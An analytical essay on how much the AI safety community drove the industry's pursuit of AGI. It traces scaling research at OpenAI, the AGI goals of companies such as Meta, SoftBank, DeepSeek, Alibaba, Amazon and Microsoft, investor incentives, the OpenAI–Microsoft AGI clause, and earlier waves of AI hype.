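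The safety community's contribution was larger at OpenAI. Four of the ten people who wrote Kaplan's paper (Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei) later helped found Anthropic. Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra commented on it. The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, lists who did what on the project, which Amodei led. According to the paper, Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Christiano and another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, had joined early discussions of scaling. Amodei also wanted larger models for a safety reason, because he hoped to discuss human values with them.

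Other people at OpenAI came to believe in scaling for reasons other than worry about AI. Brown and colleagues describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling, and Amodei thinks Sutskever may have been the first to believe in it. Alec Radford, who built GPT-1, first showed that a language model could learn a task from a few examples. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. He joined Anthropic at the end of 2020, but that doesn't show that worry about AI had brought him to the subject.

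The sizes of other companies' models suggest how much later a model as large as GPT-3 would have appeared without OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia then built a model with 8 billion, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion, announced in February 2020. At that rate someone would have reached 175 billion in early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3. A delay of one to three years seems more likely, because some of these companies were responding to GPT-2, and paying for a model ten times larger than the last was risky for anybody who didn't expect much from it. Nobody can check this guess, but a delay of ten years would be hard to defend when so many companies were already building larger models.

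### Why DeepMind was slow

Belief in AGI did not ensure belief in scaling. By 2019 DeepMind had spent nine years trying to build AGI, and with Google's money it could have afforded to train a model like GPT-3. But its founders had looked to neuroscience for ideas, and its successes had come from games. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. DeepMind did not publish Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, until 2021. The rest of Google was not much quicker. Its researchers had invented the transformer, but according to Big Technology the company "mostly sat on" it.

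Baidu's researchers knew by 2017 that larger models and more data would reliably improve results. Greg Diamos, one of Hestness's co-authors, told Big Technology that scaling was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. But the laboratory had already begun to break up over who would control it, and Baidu did not build a model like GPT-3.

OpenAI had people who believed that scaling would continue and that it led to AGI, and they were willing to use half the company's computing power on a single model. Some of them came from the safety community, which also helped to give them the belief that scaling led to AGI. The evidence for scaling doesn't depend on the community, but the industry probably accepted that evidence sooner because of it.

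### Researchers who changed their minds

The models persuaded people whom the earlier arguments had not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton had heard about the dangers of superintelligence from Bostrom in person. *The New Yorker*'s 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, describes a conversation in which Hinton said he did not expect superintelligence before 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

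In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. That month he told *MIT Technology Review* that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, but GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He suspected that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. That inference is disputable, since GPT-4 had also read far more than any person. But it was based on what a working model could do, so he could not have made it in 2015.

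Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, after trying ChatGPT for several months. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take two decades or only a few years. Like Hinton, he had known of the safety community's arguments for years.

Both men became prominent advocates of AI safety and now use many of the community's arguments about what could go wrong, but they did not take their dates for AGI from the community. Officials may also trust scientists like them more than a chief executive, so some of the credibility that advocates add to the companies' claims came originally from experiments. The community had also contributed to those experiments, because ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3.

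### What anyone can check now

People can now measure how capable AI is without extrapolating from a loss curve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in less than ten months.

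METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers it can check, and a 50% success rate would be too low for an employee. METR is also not independent of the safety community, since it began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. An official who distrusts the community might discount METR's figures for that reason, but customers can see whether a model completes a day's worth of programming.

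The mathematical results of 2026 require less trust, because people can accept a proof without sharing the companies' hopes or the advocates' fears. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. On 24 November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the best possible method of multiplying very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

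These results make it hard to maintain that language models only imitate what they have read. They are weaker evidence that scaling alone will produce AGI, because the companies have added reinforcement learning and other methods, and Alpöge guided Claude part of the way. Mathematics and programming also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check the model's answer and reward it for being correct. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he was 90% confident of getting his country of geniuses within ten years. His main doubt about the technology was about tasks that can't be checked this way, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

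Sutton is among the doubters, although many people cite his essay in support of language models. Patel tentatively paraphrases his objection as being that a machine that learned the way people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Language models do need far more data than people. Somebody who listened to speech for every waking hour of an eighty-year life would hear about four billion words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Amodei agrees that this is a puzzle but doubts that it matters. He compares training partly to evolution, which gave people brains well prepared for learning, whereas a language model starts from random numbers.

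In July 2025 Big Technology listed Hassabis and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among those who thought human-level AI would take further breakthroughs. Their comments predate the proofs of 2026, which should have weakened such doubts somewhat. Hassabis still expects AGI in about 2030, so he evidently thinks the breakthroughs will come soon. LeCun is much more sceptical about language models, but Meta still announced in the summer of 2025 that it would build superintelligence.

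## Companies that took up AGI without founders from the safety community

At least seven prominent companies now pursue AGI or superintelligence although nobody from the safety community founded them: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. If they took up AGI independently, OpenAI and its closest rivals might also have done so without the safety community. But their interest in AGI shows only that the idea spreads easily once somebody has made it look promising if they were copying OpenAI.

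This list excludes Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started in 2024, because both men had co-founded OpenAI and brought its goal of building AGI with them.

Leaders who aimed at AGI before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 were probably acting from conviction, while those who announced it afterwards may have been imitating OpenAI. This test is rough, because ChatGPT was also evidence of what AI could do, so a later announcement could be sincere. ChatGPT helped to change the mind of Bengio, who had no AI company to promote. Companies that aimed at AGI earlier might also have been imitating DeepMind or reacting to GPT-3.

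| Company | First explicit goal | Reason given | Link to OpenAI, DeepMind or writing on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2010 as a prediction, 2024 as a goal | Computers are bound to outdo people | Reasoning like Kurzweil's; later a large investor in OpenAI |
| Meta | 2013 for its laboratory, January 2024 for the company | Its products need general intelligence, and good researchers want hard problems | Tried to buy DeepMind; later hired from OpenAI |
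| Microsoft | 2019, with OpenAI | Benefits for everyone; privately, fear of Google | Investor in OpenAI; a DeepMind co-founder runs its superintelligence team |
| Zhipu | By 2023, with forerunners in 2021 | To make machines think like people | Its founders' earlier work answered GPT-3 |
| DeepSeek | April 2023 | Curiosity | Its founder cites GPT-3 |
| Amazon | August 2023 | To build its most ambitious language models | Invested in Anthropic a month later |
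| Alibaba | February 2025 for AGI, September 2025 for superintelligence | It will solve problems people can't, and will need huge data centres | Followed DeepSeek's success; borrowed Silicon Valley's vocabulary |

### Meta

Facebook, now Meta, started an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun in December 2013. His announcement, which Drobnis (2013) reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, made only a vague promise of "major advances in Artificial Intelligence". However, *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that LeCun gave the laboratory the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, he said he wanted a system that was "unambiguously intelligent".

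LeCun had been working on neural networks since the 1980s, so he did not need the safety community to interest him in AGI, which he thought was a long way off. Programs in 2015 could not infer, for example, that someone who picks up a bottle and leaves the room has probably stood up, walked through a door and taken the bottle along. LeCun believed that they would have to learn to do this by observing the world without labels or corrections, and he admitted that nobody had "a basic principle on which to build this". His laboratory aimed for AGI, but Facebook had no AGI narrative because he did not claim that AGI was near.

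Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was less interested in general intelligence. Around the time the laboratory opened, he tried to buy DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned him down because Zuckerberg did not think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg remembers Hassabis mainly as a skilled negotiator who played him off against Google, as Sharma (2024) reports in *‘Respect’: Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg on how Google DeepMind CEO negotiated*. If Hassabis always preferred Google, the virtual reality story may be partly a flattering explanation for his choice.

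But Zuckerberg's actions support Hassabis's account. In March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, he agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets. In 2021 he renamed his company Meta, after the metaverse, the shared virtual world he planned to build.

In November 2015 Mark Zuckerberg wanted Facebook's AI to surpass people at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition" within five to ten years, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015). CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* reported that he soon explained that such computers would not be thinking or "generally better" than people, although "general cognition" sounds like AGI.

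Jerome Pesenti, who was Facebook's head of AI by 2020, told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI." He thought it was wrong to treat human intelligence as a single general-purpose system. He also disliked the term because it had become associated with debates about the singularity. The enthusiasts and the safety community had both helped to spread talk of the singularity, so they may have made AGI less attractive to some companies. Facebook's chief technology officer still judged the laboratory by what it did for products, such as translating posts and finding hate speech.

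Meta bought much of its computing power for reasons other than AGI. In an April 2024 interview (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*), Meta's chief executive said the company ran short of graphics chips while struggling to catch up with TikTok. Its short-video service, Reels, had to choose from hundreds of millions of videos instead of a few thousand posts by people a user followed. Zuckerberg ordered enough chips for Reels, then doubled the order in case something else came along, which he expected would also involve content.

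ChatGPT came along instead. Meta set up a second AI group to put similar technology into its apps, and Zuckerberg described to Patel how its work led him to AGI:

1. Meta at first thought that its assistants would mostly help people talk to businesses and online personalities, which did not obviously require AGI.
2. It gave programming little priority in Llama 2, its 2023 language model, because few people ask for code on WhatsApp.
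3. It then found that training on code made models more rigorous on other subjects.
4. Even customer service turned out to need reasoning, since customers often don't know exactly what they want.
5. If a rival solved reasoning, Meta's basic chatbot would be "lame" by comparison. So Meta had to "solve general intelligence".

The third and fourth steps are discoveries Meta could have made without hearing anyone talk about AGI. The fifth depends on competitors, because an advertising company doesn't need the best possible chatbot until someone else offers its users one.

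Zuckerberg announced Meta's new goal in January 2024, just over a year after ChatGPT came out. "Our long-term vision is to build general intelligence," he wrote, in a caption quoted by VentureBeat. He had no precise definition of general intelligence and no date for reaching it. According to The Star's *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024), he adopted the goal largely to attract the best engineers. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, also linked the announcement to recruitment and to catching up with OpenAI.

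LeCun had used the same reasoning in 2013, before OpenAI existed. He thought a laboratory needed ambitious long-term goals to attract talented people. It was enough then for the laboratory's director to have them. By 2024 researchers could choose between several companies that promised AGI, and the chief executive had to promise it too.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg went further, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and reporting "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves. He said that unnamed rivals wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on "a dole of its output", whereas Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals and be better friends. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, often through smart glasses.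 Meta sells smart glasses and runs the world's largest social networks, so the future he described fit its existing business well.

In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming for such a large investment. Zuckerberg's letter mentions self-improving AI, a "decisive period" in the years to 2030 and "novel safety concerns", all familiar from writing on AI risk. But by 2025 anyone in the industry could have picked up these ideas from a competitor. Meta was also hiring its competitors' staff, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI.

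Safety concerns made Zuckerberg more cautious about letting anyone download and modify Meta's models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might retreat from open releases. But according to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg defended them again in August 2026, in an essay about a future in which everyone has an all-knowing AI agent. Fortune noted that critics found it fantastical.

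Facebook's researchers seem to have aimed at human-like intelligence because they believed in it. Zuckerberg took up the goal ten years later because of competition, and he may have come to believe in it since.

### SoftBank's early belief

Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank and still runs it, passes the test of dates more easily than anyone else on the list. In June 2010, according to Quartz, he presented a vision for the company, which SoftBank says came out of a year of discussion among about 20,000 employees. CNN reported that the vision looked as far ahead as 2300 and predicted that computers would eventually outperform their creators in practically every part of life.

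Son's reasoning was similar to Moravec's and Kurzweil's but cruder. SiliconANGLE's *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010) explains that he compared the number of neurons in the brain, which he put at 30 billion, with the number of transistors on a chip, because both can be on or off. He expected that by 2018 chips would have more transistors than the brain has neurons, and that in 20 to 30 years machines would resemble people in perception, emotion and function.

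The comparison is weak because a neuron does far more than a transistor. A neuron combines signals from thousands of other neurons, and learning changes how strongly each one affects it. Moravec and Kurzweil had at least tried to estimate how much computing the brain does. In 2020 Nvidia released the A100, a chip with 54 billion transistors, and nobody thought it could feel anything.

Son nevertheless acted on his belief. In 2016 he bought the British chip designer ARM for $32 billion. The Japan Times (2017) reports that in February 2017 he predicted a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years, and said this was "why I acquired ARM". Total Telecom (2017) reports that he called the coming change "the birth of super intelligence" and gave it as a reason for starting a giant investment fund.

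The fund bought shares in taxi apps and, disastrously, in the office-rental company WeWork. Son had believed in superhuman machines since at least 2010, had billions of dollars and enjoyed risky bets, but he did not start a laboratory to build AGI. Buying a chip designer first was reasonable, since he thought everything depended on the number of transistors. His case is good evidence that a rich person could believe in superintelligence without the safety community, and that this belief did not automatically produce a company like DeepMind.

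After ChatGPT, Son's forecasts became more specific. In October 2023 he predicted AGI within ten years and "Artificial Super Intelligence", 10,000 times as intelligent as people, within twenty. A Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *SoftBank CEO Says AGI Will Come Within 10 Years* notes that until then he had typically talked about the "singularity", Kurzweil's word. By June 2024 he was saying that he had been born to create artificial superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024), and SoftBank has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors. So Son already had the conviction, but he adopted the newer vocabulary from other people and eventually invested in a company that others had built.

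### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. According to Lily Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and was already convinced in 2008 that AI would change the world. Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026) calls him the only head of a major Chinese AI company who has never worked in an American laboratory. He is therefore unlikely to have got his interest in AGI from the safety community in California.

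High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and started DeepSeek a month later. Liang had begun collecting the necessary computers much earlier, although the timing of the announcement suggests imitation. He told Yu that High-Flyer had about 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021 it built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s for a billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. People in the industry regard 10,000 chips as about the minimum for training a large language model from scratch, and by 2023 no more than five companies in China had more than that.

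Liang said that his hedge fund would have needed only a few of the chips for trading, and that he was mostly curious about what AI could do. He was recruiting researchers at the time, so he had a reason to sound curious, but a business partner's recollection, quoted by Fortune (2025), supports his account. The partner recalled that when they first met, Liang talked about training his own models on 10,000 chips. He could explain the plan only by saying that it would change the game, and nobody took him seriously.

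Another Fortune (2025) article suggests a more practical motive. Regulators had cracked down on computerised trading, and High-Flyer moved closer to a subject the government favoured. This may help explain the timing of the fund's announcement, but Liang had already been building up his stock of computers for years.

His explanation of why AGI might be possible also sounds like his own. He suspected that human thinking might essentially be putting language together in one's head, in which case a language model could develop into humanlike AGI. He wanted to test this, and told Yu that he probably could not find a commercial reason for the research even if he had to.

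Liang developed these ideas partly in response to OpenAI's work. He said he was influenced by the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and by GPT-3 in 2020, which made it clear to him that progress would take a lot of computing power. He bought most of his chips the following year. He began hiring for the new project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and one of his first aims was to reproduce GPT-4. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not seem to have influenced him directly, but people with ties to the safety community had helped build GPT-3, so the community may have influenced him indirectly.

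Liang was still confident a year later, saying in the July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come "in our lifetimes". He compared mathematics and programming to the board game Go, as fields where a machine might teach itself to a high level. He also complained that Chinese companies were used to following American inventions. "OpenAI is not a god," he said. He didn't want to imitate OpenAI, but he was pursuing the same goal.

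ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", and not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. Hassabis explained DeepMind's purpose in a similar way. DeepSeek's statement shows that a company can adopt AGI as its goal without mentioning the danger.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, which makes the GLM language models, in 2019. The company's motto was to make machines think like people. One of the founders, Tang Jie, led the work on Wu Dao 2.0, a model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, though it used only some of them at a time. At the presentation, the academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that big models and big computers were the way to AGI.

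That was seventeen months before ChatGPT, so at least some people in Chinese AI did not wait for a successful product. But they had seen GPT-3, and the size of Wu Dao suggests they wanted to beat it. Zhipu's leaders have since said they aimed for AGI from the beginning. The company's motto about machines that think like people makes this plausible, but founders often describe their original aims in terms that became popular later.

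### Alibaba and Amazon

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud-computing company, is a better example of imitation. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was now its main objective. A month earlier, DeepSeek had become famous worldwide for its R1 model.

That September he devoted a speech to the path towards artificial superintelligence. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he called AGI apparently inevitable and described three stages:

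1. Models learn from people, using the enormous amount of text on the internet.
2. Models assist people by using tools and writing programs. Wu thought AI had reached this stage.
3. Models improve themselves and surpass people.

The third stage requires models that can redesign themselves and run their own training, which is Good's idea from 1965. The models also need raw data about the physical world. For example, Wu said car makers now rely on customer surveys and meetings to plan next year's model. He thought an AI with direct access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car.

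The second requirement would be good for Alibaba's business, because customers would have to connect their vehicles and factories to AI in the cloud, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. Wu predicted that only five or six companies in the world would be able to provide cloud computing on the necessary scale, and he promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, over three years. He asked how people would live alongside superintelligence and answered that he was optimistic, without mentioning any danger from it.

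In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra calls the speech the first serious attempt by a major Chinese technology company to promote superintelligence, and says that it "borrows heavily from Silicon Valley's apocalyptic optimism". She still thinks Wu is sincere. Jordan Schneider, who introduces her article, agrees but thought that investors' enthusiasm for AI spending explained the speech better. Alibaba's share price had just jumped. Wu may well believe what he said, but by the time he said it, there was already a great deal of evidence for his view and money behind it.

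Amazon changed its language at a more revealing time, nine months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2022 Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for its voice assistant, Alexa, said that he wanted AI to become more general, but that he did not mean a machine that could do everything. In August 2023 Amazon put him in charge of a team with AGI in its name, whose job was to build the company's most ambitious language models. The next month it announced its first investment in Anthropic. In 2024 it opened another AGI laboratory under David Luan, a former vice-president of OpenAI. Amazon has talked about AGI much less dramatically than OpenAI has, and may mean little more by the term than very good general-purpose AI.

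### Why Microsoft is not a clean case

Microsoft committed itself to AGI in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, by investing $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies said they would develop computer systems that could lead to AGI. A month earlier, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told his bosses in an email, which an American court later made public, that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Scott's worry was commercial, and any large company might have shared it. But without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had to respond in some other way, perhaps by building better language models for its search engine.

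It had shown some interest of its own in 2017, when it created a research group of about 100 people to work on more general AI, partly to compete with DeepMind. But this is not independent evidence either, since the safety community had played some part in DeepMind's development.

Microsoft's more recent plans are also linked to DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI, and in November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team. Microsoft had just renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, which had limited its freedom to pursue AGI alone. Suleyman, who had already been concerned about safety while at DeepMind, promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would stay under human control. Microsoft is an example of how the AGI narrative can spread through investments and appointments, but it is unclear whether the company would have come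 up with it alone.

### What the spread of AGI goals is evidence for

These companies are strong evidence that AI companies today would pursue AGI without the AI safety community. They pursue it to keep up with competitors, recruit researchers, sell cloud computing or satisfy a founder's curiosity, and none of these reasons depends on warnings about extinction. Meta and Alibaba would have little reason to change their plans if those warnings stopped. DeepSeek relies heavily on recent graduates of Chinese universities, so it does not need to recruit from LessWrong.

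China is a partial test of what happens with fewer advocates. Afra writes that there is no Chinese Yudkowsky, and that people in Chinese AI talk constantly about AGI without really believing in it. Some eminent Chinese scientists have warned about advanced AI since 2023, but they have played a far smaller part in founding companies than the safety community has. China still produced DeepSeek and Wu's speech. But large Chinese companies said little about AGI before ChatGPT, which might suggest that AGI narratives start later without advocates.

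Politics could also explain the silence. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticised Chinese financial regulators, who then stopped the $300 billion stock-market launch of Alibaba's sister company Ant. Afra thinks many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing and stopped describing grand visions in public. Wu might have made his speech earlier in a different political climate, but he would have had less evidence to cite.

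The evidence about the past is much weaker. Six of the seven companies adopted AGI as a company goal only after they had seen what OpenAI or DeepMind could do, and the seventh, SoftBank, had predicted AGI but hadn't planned to build it. The seven companies therefore don't give seven independent reasons to think that someone would have pursued AGI without OpenAI and DeepMind.

The best evidence from before GPT-3 comes from Facebook's lab and from Son. LeCun's team at Facebook was trying to build human-like intelligence, but he did not claim that it was near. Son told investors that superhuman machines were coming, but he had no team working on them. DeepMind and OpenAI were unusual in having both a team and a prediction, and the safety community had helped start both companies. Without them, somebody might still have combined a lab like LeCun's with predictions like Son's, especially once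 language models began to make money.

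## What companies gain by talking about AGI

A company that says AGI is near may raise more money, hire better researchers, persuade customers to buy sooner and win favours from governments. OpenAI also had a contract with Microsoft whose terms depended on AGI. If these gains are large enough, companies have a reason to keep talking about AGI, whoever gave them the idea. It is less obvious that they gain from talking about human extinction, because businesses rarely advertise that their products could kill people.

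### The investor's arithmetic

Capital is the largest of these gains, because leading models are expensive to build. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, quotes a 2018 email in which Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI had been trying to build AGI since 2015, so the goal did not come from the need for money, though that need gave OpenAI a reason to keep advertising it.

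An investor can value a company by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 90% chance of becoming a $50 billion software business. That chance is worth $45 billion. If the investor also sees a 2% chance that the company will build AGI and be worth $20 trillion, that chance is worth $400 billion, almost nine times as much, even though it is very unlikely to happen.

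Money that arrives later is worth less. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year divides by 1.2 for each year of waiting:

| What the investor believes | Value on paper | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $50 billion in 5 years | $45 billion | $18 billion |
| 2% chance of $20 trillion in 15 years | $400 billion | $26 billion |
| 2% chance of $20 trillion in 5 years | $400 billion | $161 billion |
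| 0.2% chance of $20 trillion in 5 years | $40 billion | $16 billion |

Moving AGI from 15 years away to 5 makes it worth six times as much, so a founder gains by saying that AGI is both possible and near. Raising its probability from 0.2% to 2% makes it worth ten times as much, and hardly anyone has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart. Proving that the software business is certain to succeed would add only $2 billion. The idea of AGI would raise more money whether a founder got it from Yudkowsky or Kurzweil.

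The argument doesn't work on investors who put the chance of AGI at zero. Bruce Klein could have shown people the same table in 2005. Microsoft's Kevin Scott testified that before ChatGPT "most of the people at Microsoft were very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI's early investors also could not have received all the profits from AGI, because OpenAI capped their returns and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. If the caps totaled $100 billion, a 2% chance of AGI was worth at most $2 billion to them, even if the company might earn trillions. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, so its incentive to promise investors AGI is probably stronger now than when it started.

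AI companies now have ordinary products to sell. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that putting money into AI has become "traditional investment in something we know works". But present sales still don't easily justify the sums invested. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue. Investors must therefore expect enormous growth, though some may expect it from programming tools alone.

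Critics suspect that companies also talk about AGI to distract investors from bad news. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, writes that Altman turns to hype when he is in trouble. His example is OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy for superintelligence, which came out on a day when OpenAI's finances were in the news. Marcus's claim is hard to test because OpenAI publishes often and people have questioned its finances for years, so some announcement was bound to coincide with bad news.

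### Recruits, customers and officials

OpenAI's first researchers accepted lower pay because of its mission. The mission is probably less of a draw now that so many companies offer the same one. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that the promise of superintelligence wasn't enough to recruit them.

Talk of danger also attracts recruits, but those who take it seriously can later criticize the company for the same dangers. According to the website The State of AI, the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned that September, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

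There is less evidence about customers. A manager who hears that AI will soon do most office work may buy it early for fear that competitors will. When IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM sells AI, so it had reason to publicise this. It also didn't ask about AGI, and a competitor with a better chatbot could cause the same fear. Mills points out that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, so fear may lead them to buy at first, but they will keep buying only if the product is useful to them.

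Officials who think AGI will decide the fate of nations may be more willing to help the companies building it, but they may also want to take control of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks Anthropic faces. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends nationalisation, arguing that neither company can survive as a private firm.

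### The AGI clause

Until April 2026 OpenAI could also gain from AGI under its contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the terms through several versions:

- **July 2019.** OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, which its Charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
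- **2023.** The two companies privately agreed on a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 in any case.
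- **April 2026.** OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The Decoder and Willison both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Only two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged.

According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the 2023 contract's test for AGI required both $100 billion in profit and systems that outperform people at most commercially valuable work, though people often mention only the profit. An AI that outperformed most workers but cost more to run than those workers earn would meet the Charter's definition of AGI but not the contract's.

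The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone made that decision, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The profit test gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording was about what OpenAI's systems were able to earn, which left room for legal dispute.

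The clause explains little of what Altman says about AGI, because OpenAI never declared that it had achieved AGI, and he has kept writing about superintelligence since the clause ended. The clause is better evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed in 2019. They wanted to keep AGI out of the hands of a single company, and only people who were already thinking about AGI would have come up with such a clause.

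### Grand claims in 1958 and the 1980s

People made extravagant claims about AI long before there was an AI safety community. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a computer simulating the perceptron learned only to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, after fifty tries.

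The perceptron had a military sponsor but no customers, and making it bigger did not fix its main weakness. It had only one layer of adjustable connections, so it could not learn to recognise, for example, when exactly one of two lights is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved such limits in a 1969 book, and most funders lost interest in neural networks.

The boom of the 1980s involved real businesses. Expert systems were programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules, which programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. By 1986 it was saving the company about $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook.

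Japan and the United States also raced to develop AI. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. The next year Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that the United States could lose its lead. The Pentagon started its own programme, which cost about a billion dollars over a decade. Yudkowsky was a small child at the time, so salesmen, scientists and officials can evidently persuade one another to start an AI race without his influence.

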